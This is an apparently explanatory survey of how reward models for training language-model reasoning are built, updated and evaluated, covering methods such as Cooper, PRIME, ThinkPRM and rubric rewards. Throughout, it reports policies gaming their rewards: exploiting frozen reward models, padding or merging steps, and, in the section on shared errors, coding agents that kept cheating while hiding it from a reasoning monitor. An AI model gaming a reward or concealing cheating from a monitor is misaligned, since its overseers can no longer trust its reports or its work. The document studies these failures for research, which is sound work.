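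Ensembles fail when all their members share an error. If all five models in the example had missed the flaw and scored the solution about 2.0, neither rule would have rejected it. Coste and colleagues varied only the fine-tuning of their reward models. Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles whose members differed in pretraining worked better but didn't eliminate the problem. Policies trained for factual accuracy still wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for summary quality wrote too much, and chat policies overused formulaic layouts.

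Stopping early is the simplest defence, and developers commonly train for only a few passes over the prompts. To know when to stop, they need a measure of quality other than the reward model's score, which keeps rising after the answers start to get worse. They can ask people to judge samples of the policy's answers to open-ended requests during training, and they can automatically test the policy on problems with known answers, although they could also use that test as the reward.

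## Reward models updated during training

Developers can retrain the reward model as the policy changes. This can correct its scores for the policy's new answers, but it doesn't fix problems with the type of label the reward model learns from. Many recent methods also replace human preferences with correctness checks, so their results reflect both the retraining and the change in labels.

### What updating requires

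Updating a reward model during training requires fresh answers from the current policy, labels for those answers, and a rule for when to retrain. Fresh answers take almost no extra computation, because reinforcement learning already samples them at every step. Labels are harder to get, because people can't label answers as fast as a training run produces them. Recent methods instead take labels from an answer checker, from the order in which successive policies appeared, or from agreement among sampled answers.

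If developers rarely retrain the reward model, the policy has longer to exploit each version, but Ackermann and colleagues found that retraining too often can disrupt training. The two best-documented methods for reasoning make a small update to the reward model at every training step.

### Cooper: a checker supplies the labels

*Cooper* trains a mathematics policy alongside a reward model that takes the question, the policy's solution and a reference answer as input. Before joint training starts, the reward model learns from 58,700 solutions that were written by 11 language models and labelled right or wrong. A rule-based checker called Math-Verify and a language model both labelled the solutions, and the researchers kept only those on which the two agreed.

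Each step of joint training then works as follows.

1. The policy writes 16 solutions to a question.
2. The reward model scores them, and training makes the solutions that scored above the group's average more likely.
3. Math-Verify compares the final answers with the reference answer, and the program picks one accepted solution at random.
4. A second language model rewrites that solution so that it reaches a wrong answer. If Math-Verify still accepts the answer, the model tries again.
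5. The reward model trains on the resulting pair with the Bradley–Terry loss. If there is no usable pair, it skips the question.

The format is the same as in RLHF, but the labels record correctness and the reward model keeps changing.

Math-Verify rarely accepts a wrong solution, but it often fails to recognise a right answer in an unusual format. In a test on 1,098 solutions, 549 of them correct, it accepted 360, of which 345 were correct. Its precision was 96%, but its recall was only 63%.

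Precision matters more than recall here because an accepted solution becomes a training label. Accepting a wrong solution would teach the reward model to favour an error, while rejecting a correct one only removes a candidate. If 8 of the 16 solutions are correct and the checker recognises each independently with probability 0.63, it misses all eight about once in 2,800 questions. In practice the misses probably cluster, because an awkward answer format affects every solution to the same question. The reward model would then rarely train on such questions.

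The 96% precision also depends on how often the policy is right. Math-Verify accepted 15 of the 549 wrong solutions, or 2.7%. If only one solution in ten were correct, the same error rates would give about 72% precision, so the labels are probably least reliable on the hardest problems.

Rejected solutions would make poor negative examples, since 28% of those in the test were correct. Rewriting a correct solution to reach a different answer largely avoids this problem and keeps the two solutions similar in style. However, the reward model never trains on the policy's own wrong solutions. If the policy finds an unusual trick that earns high scores, training on these pairs may not lower its score.

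The researchers compared *Cooper* with two alternatives trained on the same 10,000 problems. One rewarded the policy directly with Math-Verify's results, and the other used *Cooper*'s initial reward model without updating it. The averages below cover five mathematics tests.

| Reward | Qwen 2.5 1.5B, MATH500 | Qwen 2.5 1.5B, average | Llama 3.2 1B, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 54.6% | 54.6% | 38.5% |
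| Math-Verify only | 57.6% | 57.5% | 42.2% |
| Frozen reward model | 29.7% | 29.2% | 24.8% |
| *Cooper* | 58.1% | 58.0% | 42.7% |

(The paper prints an average of 38.9% for the frozen reward model with Qwen, but its five scores average 29.2%.)

With the frozen reward model, the Qwen policy's accuracy on MATH500 fell from 58% to below 52% around step 120, while its average reward rose to nearly 1.0. Under *Cooper*, the reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy reached 58.05%. The frozen reward model was trained on correctness labels and given the reference answer, so training on human preferences can't explain the collapse.

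Updating the reward model prevented a severe failure but improved little on using the checker, Math-Verify, alone. *Cooper* outperformed Math-Verify by an average of only 0.54 points with Qwen and 0.50 with Llama, which could be chance variation between training runs. Both policy models were small, and their solutions were limited to 3,072 tokens.

The reward model's accuracy on a fixed test set stayed near 89.7% throughout joint training, so updating it didn't make it more accurate in general. The benefit probably came from how it scored the current policy's answers, which a fixed test set doesn't include.

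### PRIME: step rewards from whole-solution labels

A checker like Math-Verify marks only the final answer. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, describe a method called PRIME that turns such marks into a reward for every token. It relies on a formula from *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024):

r(token) = β log [ φ(token | earlier text) / π₀(token | earlier text) ]

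The reward model φ is a language model, and π₀ is the fixed starting model. A token gets a positive reward if φ assigns it a higher probability than π₀ does. The constant β, here 0.05, only scales the reward.

The token rewards add up to a score for the whole solution. A logistic function converts that score into a probability that the solution is correct, and training adjusts the reward model to bring this probability closer to the checker's mark. For example, if a solution's three steps earn 0.4, −1.5 and 0.1, the total is −1.0 and the probability is 0.27. The policy update then mainly makes the second step less likely.

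Training constrains only the total, so the reward model has to learn from many solutions which steps tend to appear in failed ones. It is not guaranteed to assign the −1.5 to the false step. Still, *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* found that adding step-level labels did not further improve results when such models selected among sampled solutions.

PRIME starts the policy and the reward model from the same language model, so every token reward is zero at first and the reward model doesn't need a separate training stage. At each training step, the policy writes four solutions to each of 256 problems, and a checker marks them. PRIME drops problems that are too easy or too hard, calculates the token rewards, and trains the reward model on the same solutions and marks. The policy then learns from both the token rewards and the checker's marks. Unlike *Cooper*, PRIME trains the reward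 model on the policy's own wrong solutions, so each update lowers any inflated scores they received.

Cui and colleagues tested PRIME on a seven-billion-parameter model, using five mathematics tests and two programming tests. Average accuracy rose from 28.8% to 41.0% after 240 training steps, and to about 44% after 592. They report an average of 36.9% after 240 steps with the checker's marks alone, but the seven scores they list average 38.1%, which reduces PRIME's advantage from 4.1 points to 2.9. In two larger runs, one with more steps and one with more solutions per problem, they report advantages of 3.7 and 4.4 points.

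PRIME also reached the same training reward in 40% as many steps. Each step took longer (680 seconds instead of 531), but the total time was still roughly half. Both methods used the same checker, so a better source of labels can't explain this gain.

Cui and colleagues also tested updating directly, by comparing frozen and updated copies of a reward model trained in advance on 500,000 examples from other language models. The frozen copy at first distinguished the policy's right and wrong solutions accurately, but it became less accurate as the policy changed. The updated copy became more accurate and trained a better policy. A reward model without this advance training, updated from the start on the policy's own solutions, performed best. Answers from the current policy were apparently more useful for training the reward model than a large set of answers from other models.

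*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) adapts the idea to AI agents. Its method learns step rewards from pairs of attempts at a task, using a loss equivalent to a Bradley–Terry model, so it doesn't depend on labelling each attempt separately.

### A verifier that learned to reject everything

*RL Tango* (2025) argues that PRIME's reward model remains easy to exploit because it always gives the same solution the same score. It proposes a generative verifier that writes a judgment of each step and then a verdict on the whole solution. The verifier is trained with reinforcement learning and rewarded when its verdict matches an answer check. The policy is rewarded for a right answer and for each step the verifier approves. In a ten-step solution, each approved step earns 0.1 and each rejected step earns −0.1.

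When both models were trained together, the policy's early solutions were mostly wrong, so the verifier quickly learned to label every solution incorrect. If 90 of 100 solutions are wrong, such a verifier is right 90% of the time but doesn't help the policy distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones. The researchers fixed this by weighting each solution in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of solutions in its class, correct or incorrect. In this example, the weighting reduces the total influence of the wrong solutions from nine times that of the correct ones to three times.

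With this correction, *RL Tango* reports an average relative improvement of 25.5% on five competition mathematics tests over training on final answers alone. The verifier also did well at finding wrong steps in a separate test, although it was trained without step labels.

### Mutual-Taught: updating a preference model without a checker

Most chatbot requests have no answer that can be checked. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) updates a preference reward model without a checker or new human labels. The current reward model ranks several answers from the policy, and direct preference optimisation trains the policy on the resulting pairs. The old and new policies then both answer further prompts. The researchers label the new policy's answer to each prompt as better, retrain the reward model on these pairs, and use it to train the policy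 again.

Two safeguards limit the damage from bad labels. Training stops if the new policy's answers beat the old policy's less than 60% of the time, and a filter discards pairs in which the new answer scores far below the old one. But both rely on the current reward model, so neither gives independent evidence of improvement.

Shi and colleagues used an eight-billion-parameter Llama model and about 60,000 general prompts, and GPT-4 judged the final policies. The AlpacaEval 2 figures are corrected for answer length.

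| Method | Reward model | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | None | 23.1% | 20.6% |
| Repeated preference optimisation | Frozen | 47.2% | 34.7% |
| Mutual-Taught | Updated | 54.1% | 38.4% |

Updating the reward model during training helped on chat and technical questions without any correctness labels. The reward model's score on RewardBench's reasoning section also rose from 86.4% to 95.7%, though part of that rise may reflect the differences in style between the section's correct and wrong maths solutions.

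Shi and colleagues warn that their method may converge slowly on tasks that involve complex logical reasoning, and that too many rounds may cause overoptimisation.

"Newer is better" is a weak label for reasoning. Suppose the old policy solves 50% of problems and the new one solves 60%, independently of each other. The new solution is right and the old one wrong in 30% of pairs, the reverse is true in 20%, and both are right or both are wrong in the other half. The label would therefore be wrong for 40% of the pairs that differ in correctness, even though the new policy is better.

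### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, the reward model learns to score trusted answers above the policy's answers, while the policy learns to reduce the difference in scores. Shi and colleagues cite the example of *Adversarial preference optimization* (Cheng and colleagues, 2024), which presents training as a game between the two models.

The approach labels new data automatically by treating every answer from the policy as worse than a trusted one. In reasoning tasks, these labels are wrong whenever the policy's solution is correct. The reward model can also learn to distinguish trusted solutions from the policy's by their style, without checking any steps.

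Other researchers use an adversary to look for weaknesses in the reward model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists one such method, Adversarial Reward Auditing, which examines the reward model's internal representations for signs that the policy is exploiting a shortcut.

### How both models can settle on the same error

The main objection to joint training is that the two models can come to share the same error. For example, if a reward model overrates solutions that end with a confident sentence, the policy learns to add one. A scheme like Mutual-Taught's then labels these newer solutions as better in the next set of pairs, so the reward model learns to score such endings even higher. Its accuracy on the new labels can rise while the policy gets worse at mathematics.

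Wang and colleagues argue that updates often stabilise such blind spots instead of removing them. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, similarly warn that the models may adapt to one another while "performance under independent criteria stagnates or declines".

*Co-RL* (2026) reports experiments on methods in which a policy generates its own rewards. One of them, TTRL, samples several answers to a question and treats the most common one as correct. If a policy gives the right answer 35% of the time and one particular wrong answer 45% of the time, the wrong answer will usually become the label, and training will make it more common. In the experiments, TTRL's labels became less accurate during training, and performance collapsed late in the run.

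*Co-RL* instead had a Qwen model and a Llama model supply each other's rewards. Both avoided the collapse, and each finished about 22 percentage points above its TTRL counterpart on MATH-500. Two models from different families are less likely to share an error, but they still learn from much of the same public text, and a mistake common to both would go uncorrected.

A better evaluator may also change how the policy cheats without stopping the cheating. Wang and colleagues describe an experiment in which a monitor could detect cheating by reading coding agents' written reasoning. When the researchers made the monitor part of the training reward, the agents kept cheating, but their reasoning no longer revealed it.

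Several 2026 methods keep part of the system fixed or bring in outside information:

- *Evidence-Augmented Policy Optimization with Reward Co-Evolution for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) retrains its reward model only on examples that pass a strict test of consistency with the outcome.
- *Sci-CoE* (2026) trains a solver and a verifier on a small number of labelled problems first, then continues without correct answers.
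- *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) updates the scoring criteria along with the policy but freezes the judge that applies them.

These safeguards differ in strength. An outcome test corrects the reward model throughout training, whereas a labelled first stage can't correct errors that develop later. A frozen judge keeps one part of the reward fixed, but the policy can still learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

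The checkers in *Cooper* and PRIME also supply outside information throughout training. But they can't reject an invalid argument that reaches the right answer, so both reward models could still come to favour such arguments.

### Separating updating from correctness labels

To measure the effect of updating the reward model alone, an experiment has to keep the source of the labels the same. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) did this for preferences by using a seven-billion-parameter reward model in place of human labellers and training much smaller reward models on its choices. In each of four rounds, the researchers collected preferences on the latest policy's answers to 1,000 chat instructions, retrained the smaller reward model, and ran reinforcement learning again.

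In the first round, the true reward fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200, but in the fourth it stayed positive even at high divergence. The improvement didn't depend on having more data, since it held even when the reward model trained only on the newest 1,000 instructions. Keeping the pairs from every round worked even better.

Updating the reward model therefore reduces overoptimisation without any correctness labels, provided that the new labels come from a source other than the policy or the reward model. In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, gains levelled off after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four. A badly overoptimised policy was hard to repair, and restarting from the original policy each round gave the most reliable results. The policy had only 410 million parameters, and the task was following instructions, not extended reasoning.

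In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) trained generative reward models with verifiable rewards, then used them to train policies. They used correctness labels throughout and varied the answers the reward models learned from. Reward models trained on the policy's own answers worked better than those trained on other answers. They also beat GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model that was prompted but not specially trained. Because the reward models were trained before the policies, some of the benefit credited to continual updating may come from initially training the reward model on suitable answers.

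Aggarwal and colleagues also measured the effect of label quality with fixed verifiers. They trained a four-billion-parameter model on problems whose answers are equations, matrices and similar objects, using three verifiers to compare its answers with the reference answers. The first row below is for competition problems with simpler answers.

| Training problems | Math-Verify | Small trained verifier | GPT-OSS-120B |
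|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly simple answers | 28.7% | 29.9% | 30.5% |
| Complex mathematical objects | 16.3% | 9.5% | 31.8% |

The figures are average test scores, and the model scored 13.3% before training. The choice of verifier hardly mattered when answers were easy to compare, but when they were hard to compare, the best verifier gave a large gain and the small trained one left the policy scoring lower than before training. *Cooper* retrains its reward model on Math-Verify's labels, so its method would work much less well where Math-Verify performs badly.

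A frozen model that reasons before it scores may also be harder to exploit. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that policies severely exploited judges that answered without reasoning. Policies trained with reasoning judges also earned almost the maximum reward, but a stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B, rated their quality higher as training went on. Its ratings rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then abruptly. Since GPT-OSS-120B is also a language model, the policies may have found a strategy that misled both judges.

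The evidence so far suggests that updating a reward model mainly prevents the decline that occurs when the policy's outputs move beyond what the model was trained to judge, while accurate labels determine whether training improves the policy's reasoning. PRIME is a partial exception, because training with its updated reward model improved the policy more than training on the checker's marks alone, though both used the same labels. None of these experiments varies both updating and label accuracy on long solutions. That would require frozen and updated versions of both a preference model and a correctness model, with the same problems and the same number of labels for each.

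## Reward models trained on correctness

A reward model trained on correctness learns to predict whether a solution, or each step in it, is right, rather than which answer someone preferred. This removes differences of taste from the labels. Someone still has to supply those labels, and the model can misjudge solutions unlike the ones it was trained on. How much it helps with reasoning depends mostly on how closely the labels reflect logical validity.

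### Checking only the final answer

A verifiable reward is the result of an answer check, and an outcome reward model predicts that result. The answer checker applies the same rule to any solution it can read, but the reward model has learned from particular solutions and can fail on different ones that the policy produces as it changes. However, the reward model can score solutions to problems that have no reference answer, as Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in their survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*.

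Both can reward a flawed argument that reaches the right answer. *Right Is Not Enough* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens on olympiad problems. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models trained with outcome rewards, generated solutions to 146 problems with a definite answer. Mathematics graduate students with competition experience judged the reasoning, and each judgment went through three rounds of review. A solution passed only if every step followed from the problem and the earlier steps.

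| Source of problems | Problems | Right answer | Sound reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| China Mathematical Olympiad, preliminary round | 59 | 88.1% | 47.5% |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | 31 | 41.9% | 0% |
| OpenMathReasoning, a public dataset | 56 | 92.9% | 53.6% |
| All | 146 | 80.1% | 39.7% |

Of the 117 right answers, 59 came with flawed reasoning. Some solutions based a general rule on a few cases, and others assumed what they were supposed to prove. Checking only the final answers would have given all 117 solutions the same reward.

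These figures don't prove that outcome rewards caused the flaws, because Guo and colleagues didn't test the same models before reinforcement learning. Both models also date from early 2025, and current ones probably reason more soundly. But improving the model doesn't make the correctness check any better at detecting flawed reasoning.

Outcome rewards favour sound reasoning when bad reasoning usually leads to wrong answers. Suppose half of a policy's solutions are proofs and half are guesses from small cases. If proofs reach the right answer 90% of the time and guesses 30%, three-quarters of the rewarded solutions are proofs, and training makes proofs more common. If guesses also succeed 90% of the time, the reward does not favour proofs.

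A further gap is that the written reasoning may contribute nothing to the answer. *CRoS* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds a reward for reasoning that does contribute. It shuffles the steps of a correct solution and uses a frozen copy of the starting model to measure how far the probability of the answer falls. If the probability barely changes, the order of the steps evidently didn't matter. The method ranks the correct solutions to each problem by the size of the fall, then raises the reward for those near the top and lowers it for those near the bottom. It leaves the rewards for wrong solutions unchanged.

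On 500 logic and game problems of kinds that the four-billion-parameter policy hadn't trained on, accuracy was 46.8% with this reward and 41.8% with the answer check alone. A stricter score, which also required another language model to judge the reasoning sound, averaged 43.4%, against 41.4% for the comparison methods. The small second gain makes sense because strong dependence doesn't guarantee valid reasoning. A false step can greatly affect the answer, and a sound solution may consist of separate cases that work in any order.

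### Scoring every step

Process reward models also indicate where a solution goes wrong. The best labels for them come from people. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues compared a process reward model with an outcome reward model using PRM800K, their large collection of labels that people gave to individual solution steps. For each problem from MATH, each model picked one of 1,860 solutions. According to Liu and colleagues, the process model's choice was right 78.2% of the time and the outcome model's 72.4%.

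In an earlier comparison on the easier problems of GSM8K, the error rate for final answers was almost the same with a process reward model (14.1%) as with an outcome model (14.8%). But the error rate for intermediate steps was 3.5% with the process model, compared with 4.4% with the outcome model. Comparing the models only by their final answers can therefore hide much of the benefit of step labels, particularly on short problems, where a wrong step usually spoils the answer.

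Both experiments used the reward models only to choose among finished solutions, not to train a policy.

### Estimating step labels by sampling

Developers can avoid human step labels by having a model finish the solution several times from each step. If many of the continuations reach the known answer, the step was probably sound. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) used eight continuations per step. A *soft* label is the share that succeed, so two successes out of eight give 0.25. A *hard* label is "correct" if at least one succeeds and "wrong" otherwise.

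An example with invented success rates shows how this estimate errs.

| Step | Chance that one continuation succeeds | Average soft label | Chance of the hard label "correct" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, with an easy finish | 90% | 0.9 | Almost 100% |
| Correct, with a hard finish | 20% | 0.2 | 83% |
| False, but sometimes repaired later | 10% | 0.1 | 57% |

The hard label marks the difficult correct step as wrong 17% of the time (0.8⁸ ≈ 0.17) and the false step as correct 57% of the time (1 − 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.57). Sampling more continuations makes the soft label more precise but makes the hard label more likely to mark the false step as correct. With 64 continuations from the false step, at least one would succeed 99.9% of the time.

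Requiring two successes instead of one would reduce the false step's chance of passing to 19%, but it would also reject the difficult correct step half the time. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues tried every threshold from one to seven successes, and one worked best.

The estimate is an unreliable guide to whether a step is correct because it measures the chance of reaching a correct answer from that point, which researchers call the *value* of the position. This value depends on the ability of the model that writes the continuations. A correct step can have a low value because the rest of the problem is hard, and a false step can have a high value because later steps don't rely on it or happen to cancel it out.

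Zhang, Zheng and colleagues measured the damage by training the same seven-billion-parameter model on labels from different sources. They tested best-of-8 selection on seven sets of problems, where majority voting scored 66.2%. They also used ProcessBench, a test in which the reward model must find the first wrong step or report that there isn't one. Its F1 score is high only if the model does well on both flawed and sound solutions.

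| Source of step labels | Labelled solutions | Best of 8 | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling, public Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 |
| Sampling, new data | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Language model as judge, same new data | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The model trained on human labels was the best at finding errors, even though it was trained on the fewest solutions. PRM800K, the human-labelled set, contains different solutions from the other sets, so the model's advantage may not come entirely from the labelling. The comparison between sampling and the judge is cleaner because both methods labelled the same 860,000 solutions. Even the model trained on human labels found the first error in only 29.8% of flawed solutions to the hardest problems.

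The two tests rank the three larger or better sets in nearly opposite orders. Best-of-8 selection rewards a correct final answer, so a reward model can lose points for properly rejecting a correct answer with flawed steps. The differences in the best-of-8 column are small, though, and every model did worse than majority voting.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues then kept only the solutions for which sampling and the judge gave the same position for the first error, about 40% of the total. A reward model trained on these did roughly as well on ProcessBench as one trained on the judge's labels for the full set. Their final seven-billion-parameter model, which used this filter, reached an F1 score of 73.5 and chose a correct answer 67.6% of the time in best-of-8 selection, slightly more often than majority voting.

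ProcessBench also contains 521 solutions with right answers but at least one wrong step, which an answer check misses. Weighted by the number of cases, the model trained on Math-Shepherd labels located the error in about 4% of them, the model trained on human labels in 33%, and the final model in 56%. Process reward models can therefore catch many of the errors that outcome rewards miss, but very few when trained on poor labels.

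How to combine the step scores also depends on what the label means. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the scores, which makes sense if each one is the probability that a step is correct. But suppose a model trained on sampled labels gives 0.8 to every step of a ten-step solution, meaning the solution has an 80% chance of reaching the correct answer. The product is 0.11, which is far too low. The last step's score, 0.8, is the better estimate, and Zhang, Zheng and colleagues found that using it also selected better solutions for models of this kind.

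Using only the last step's score makes a process reward model work much like an outcome reward model. Four published process reward models gave their lowest score to the final step, which usually states the answer, in more than 40% of solutions. A developer may not realize that these models mostly check the answer rather than the reasoning.

### Training a policy on step scores

Pan, Lialin and colleagues (2023) ran an early trial of process rewards in reinforcement learning in *Let's Reinforce Step by Step*. They trained two small reward models on PRM800K. The process model scored each step, and the outcome model predicted whether the solution contained a wrong step. Both models therefore learned from human step labels and differed only in format.

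The process reward raised accuracy on GSM8K by up to 33% in relative terms but lowered it on MATH. The outcome reward raised accuracy on MATH by 18% and didn't help on GSM8K. Pan and colleagues suggest that their process model was too small to judge complicated mathematics.

The trial is weak evidence against step scores. The policy had 1.3 billion parameters, and when the researchers trained it on prompts from only one of the two datasets, it solved at most 2.6% of problems. At that level, a few extra solutions can produce a large relative change. The researchers also combined the step scores into one reward at the end of each solution, so they didn't test rewarding each step separately. The best result on GSM8K came from using the highest step score as the reward, which ignores every false step.

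Later experiments showed that the problem is more general, because every way of combining step scores creates its own shortcut to a higher reward. If the reward is the sum of the scores, a solution with 20 steps at 0.95 each earns 19, and adding ten trivial but correct steps with the same score raises this to 28.5. If the reward is the product, the same 20-step solution earns 0.36, but merging its contents into five longer steps at 0.95 each raises this to 0.77. Liu and colleagues cite studies in which policies learned to pad their solutions or cut them to very few steps, without solving more problems.

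PURE, one method in the survey, gives most of the weight to the lowest-scoring step. Padding a solution with extra steps therefore doesn't raise the reward, since the lowest score stays the same. Another method, PAPO, compares step scores only among solutions with correct answers. In PAPO's experiments, training on process scores alone led the policy to exploit the reward model until training collapsed.

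Researchers still disagree about whether policy training needs step labels. A theoretical result in the survey shows that outcome labels can be as statistically efficient as step labels if the data cover enough of the possible solutions. PRIME, which learned token rewards from outcome labels, supports the same view in practice. Step labels remain most useful when the reasoning itself must be valid, as in a proof.

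### Writing out the check

Most process reward models output a number for each step immediately. *Process Reward Models That Think* (Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) presents ThinkPRM, a generative version that works through each step in words before marking it. In a published example, the problem is to find the surface area of a 4 × 2 × 2 block with a unit cube cut from one corner. ThinkPRM recalculates the original area as 40, checks whether the cut removes three unit faces and exposes three new ones, and concludes that the area stays the same.

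Its training data came from an existing reasoning model.

1. QwQ-32B-Preview wrote several checks of each partial solution from PRM800K.
2. The researchers discarded checks that were too long, lacked clear verdicts or disagreed with the human label on any step.
3. They trained smaller reasoning models on the first 1,000 checks that survived, which used about 8,000 step labels.

The comparison model was an ordinary process reward model, trained from the same starting model on all 712,000 labels in the study's version of PRM800K. ThinkPRM used about 1% of those labels and scored up to 8 F1 points higher on ProcessBench. When used to select answers outside mathematics, it scored 8 points higher in physics and 4.5 points higher in programming. The physics test had only 86 questions and the programming test only 200 problems, so each difference comes from fewer than ten answers.

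Generative reward models thus greatly reduce labeling costs, but only because the starting model can already reason. The same models did much worse when prompted without the extra training. Some checks ran until they hit the length limit, and some models solved the problem themselves instead of assessing the solution. Changing a few words in the instructions could also move the F1 score by three or four points.

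The human step labels mattered even in small numbers. Khalifa and colleagues built a second training set by keeping every check whose verdict on the final answer was right. This set had 128,000 checks, compared with 65,000 in the set filtered by step labels, but it produced a substantially worse reward model. Filtering by outcome can keep checks that approve a false step and still reach the right verdict.

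ThinkPRM still has faults. Its scores cluster near 0 and 1, so they are a poor measure of how doubtful a step is. Once it marks one step as wrong, it becomes more likely to reject later steps. Writing a check of several thousand tokens for every sampled solution also adds a lot of computation to a training run.

### Right verdicts for poor reasons

People can inspect the reasons behind a generative reward model's verdict by reading its written assessment. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the reasons given by 19 language models with those given by experts. The researchers started with HelpSteer3, a dataset in which experts compared two answers and explained their choice. GPT-5 split each explanation into separate points, and the researchers kept cases with three to seven points. Each tested model then chose an answer and listed its five main reasons.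 *Rationale consistency* is the average share of the experts' points that appear in the model's list, where each reason can match only one point.

In one case, a user wanted short advertisements for a game called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. The experts preferred answer B. They noted that A left out the game's name, used hashtags and broke the length limit, and that B left out the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini both chose B. o3 identified three of the experts' four points and scored 75%. o3-mini scored 0% because it identified none of them and instead gave B's emoji, clear labels and stated length of under 100 characters as reasons.

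Over the whole test, the two models agreed with the experts' choices about equally often, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. The best models reached only about 40% consistency.

The researchers then trained reward models in two ways. In one version, the reward was 1 for choosing the experts' preferred answer and 0 otherwise. In the other, they multiplied this reward by a score for the model's reasons, so a wrong choice still received 0. The score was higher when the reasons that matched the experts' came earlier in the model's list. If the experts gave four reasons and the model's first and third matched, the score was (1/1 + 2/3)/4, or 0.42. If its fourth and fifth matched instead, the score was (1/4 + 2/5)/4, or 0.16.

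| Training | Consistency on HelpSteer3 | Consistency on creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.1% | 23.9% |
| Reward for the choice only | 21.1% | 16.8% |
| Reward for the choice and the reasons | 37.2% | 25.3% |

Rewarding only the choice made the reasons worse. The share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. Rewarding the reasons too reduced that share to almost zero. The improvement carried over poorly to creative writing, where consistency rose by 1.4 points, although rewarding the choice alone had lowered it by 7.1 points.

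Improving the reward models' reasons also improved their choices. On JudgeBench, the larger of the two models rose from 75.7% to 82.0% overall, although its mathematics score stayed at 82.1%. The smaller model's mathematics score rose from 78.6% to 91.1%.

Rationale consistency measures how well a model's reasons agree with human reasons, not whether the model's reasons are valid. If the experts overlooked a division by zero, a model that noticed it would get no credit. The method addresses one weakness of preference labels, which is that they omit the reason for a choice, but people still supply both the choice and the reason. It also needs careful written explanations, and Wang and colleagues name this need for human annotation as its main limit.

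### Pairs of better and worse reasoning

A Bradley–Terry model can learn about reasoning if its training pairs compare reasoning. The AceMath models described earlier learned from pairs of right and wrong solutions. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead uses pairs in which both solutions have the right answer, so the label can reflect only a difference in the reasoning.

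The labels came from a language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, which was given explicit criteria. It judged whether each solution's overall structure was coherent and free of needless detours, and whether the individual steps were valid and not repetitive. Because long solutions branch, backtrack and rejoin, the researchers first mapped how the steps depended on one another. DeepSeek-V3.2 then compared solutions using a summary of the whole structure and the main path to the answer. It compared each pair several times in both orders, and the researchers discarded ties and inconsistent verdicts. They trained an eight-billion-parameter model on the remaining 103,000 pairs with the usual Bradley–Terry loss.

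The resulting scores helped to find right answers, even though the model's training data contained no wrong ones. Using the scores to pick the best of 16 solutions from Qwen3-8B raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 44.7% to 64.0%.

For reinforcement learning, Zhang, Li and colleagues combined the reasoning score s with the answer check v, which is 1 or 0:

reward = v × (0.8 + 0.2 × σ(s))

Here σ is again the logistic function. A wrong answer gets a reward of 0, and a right one gets between 0.8 and 1, depending on its reasoning. The table compares this reward with one based on the answer check alone. Each figure is an average over five tests.

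| Policy | Science and general, check only | Science and general, combined | Mathematics, check only | Mathematics, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 Math 1.5B | 17.3% | 19.4% | 32.5% | 35.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 Math 7B | 27.9% | 31.1% | 44.0% | 46.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.9% | 31.8% | 20.4% | 24.2% |

The combined reward did better in all six comparisons and required about 11% more computing time on the one policy for which the researchers report it. The pairwise format therefore isn't what makes preference reward models weak at reasoning. Pairs still don't record where an error occurs or how much better one response is, but a developer can reward correctness separately and use the pairs for qualities the correctness check doesn't measure.

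The experiment doesn't show that this reward model recognises valid arguments. Two of the judge's four criteria concern efficiency, so some of the gain may come from shorter and tidier solutions. The model matched 88.6% of held-out labels, but the same judge and procedure produced those labels. No mathematician graded the trained policies' proofs.

Keeping the answer check as a multiplier limits the harm from a flawed reasoning score but doesn't eliminate it. A policy with 90% accuracy and the worst possible reasoning scores would earn about 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 on average, while one with 75% accuracy and the best possible scores would earn about 0.75. A policy that can't solve every problem could therefore, in principle, earn more by giving up some accuracy for higher-scoring reasoning.

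### Tasks without a checkable answer

Most requests have no reference answer, so their rewards again depend on human judgment in some form. Recent work usually uses a *rubric*, a list of criteria that a language model checks one by one and combines into a reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes rubrics as covering more requests but depending strongly on the quality of the judge.

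A rubric for a research report might give 0.4 for answering the question, 0.4 for citing primary sources and 0.2 for staying within a length limit. A report that misses only the citations earns 0.6, and the developer can see why, which isn't possible with a single preference score. But if no criterion covers whether the conclusion follows from the evidence, a report with an invalid argument can earn 1.0. Liu and colleagues cite evidence that policies exploit incomplete rubrics and lenient judges, so a rising rubric score doesn't guarantee better answers.

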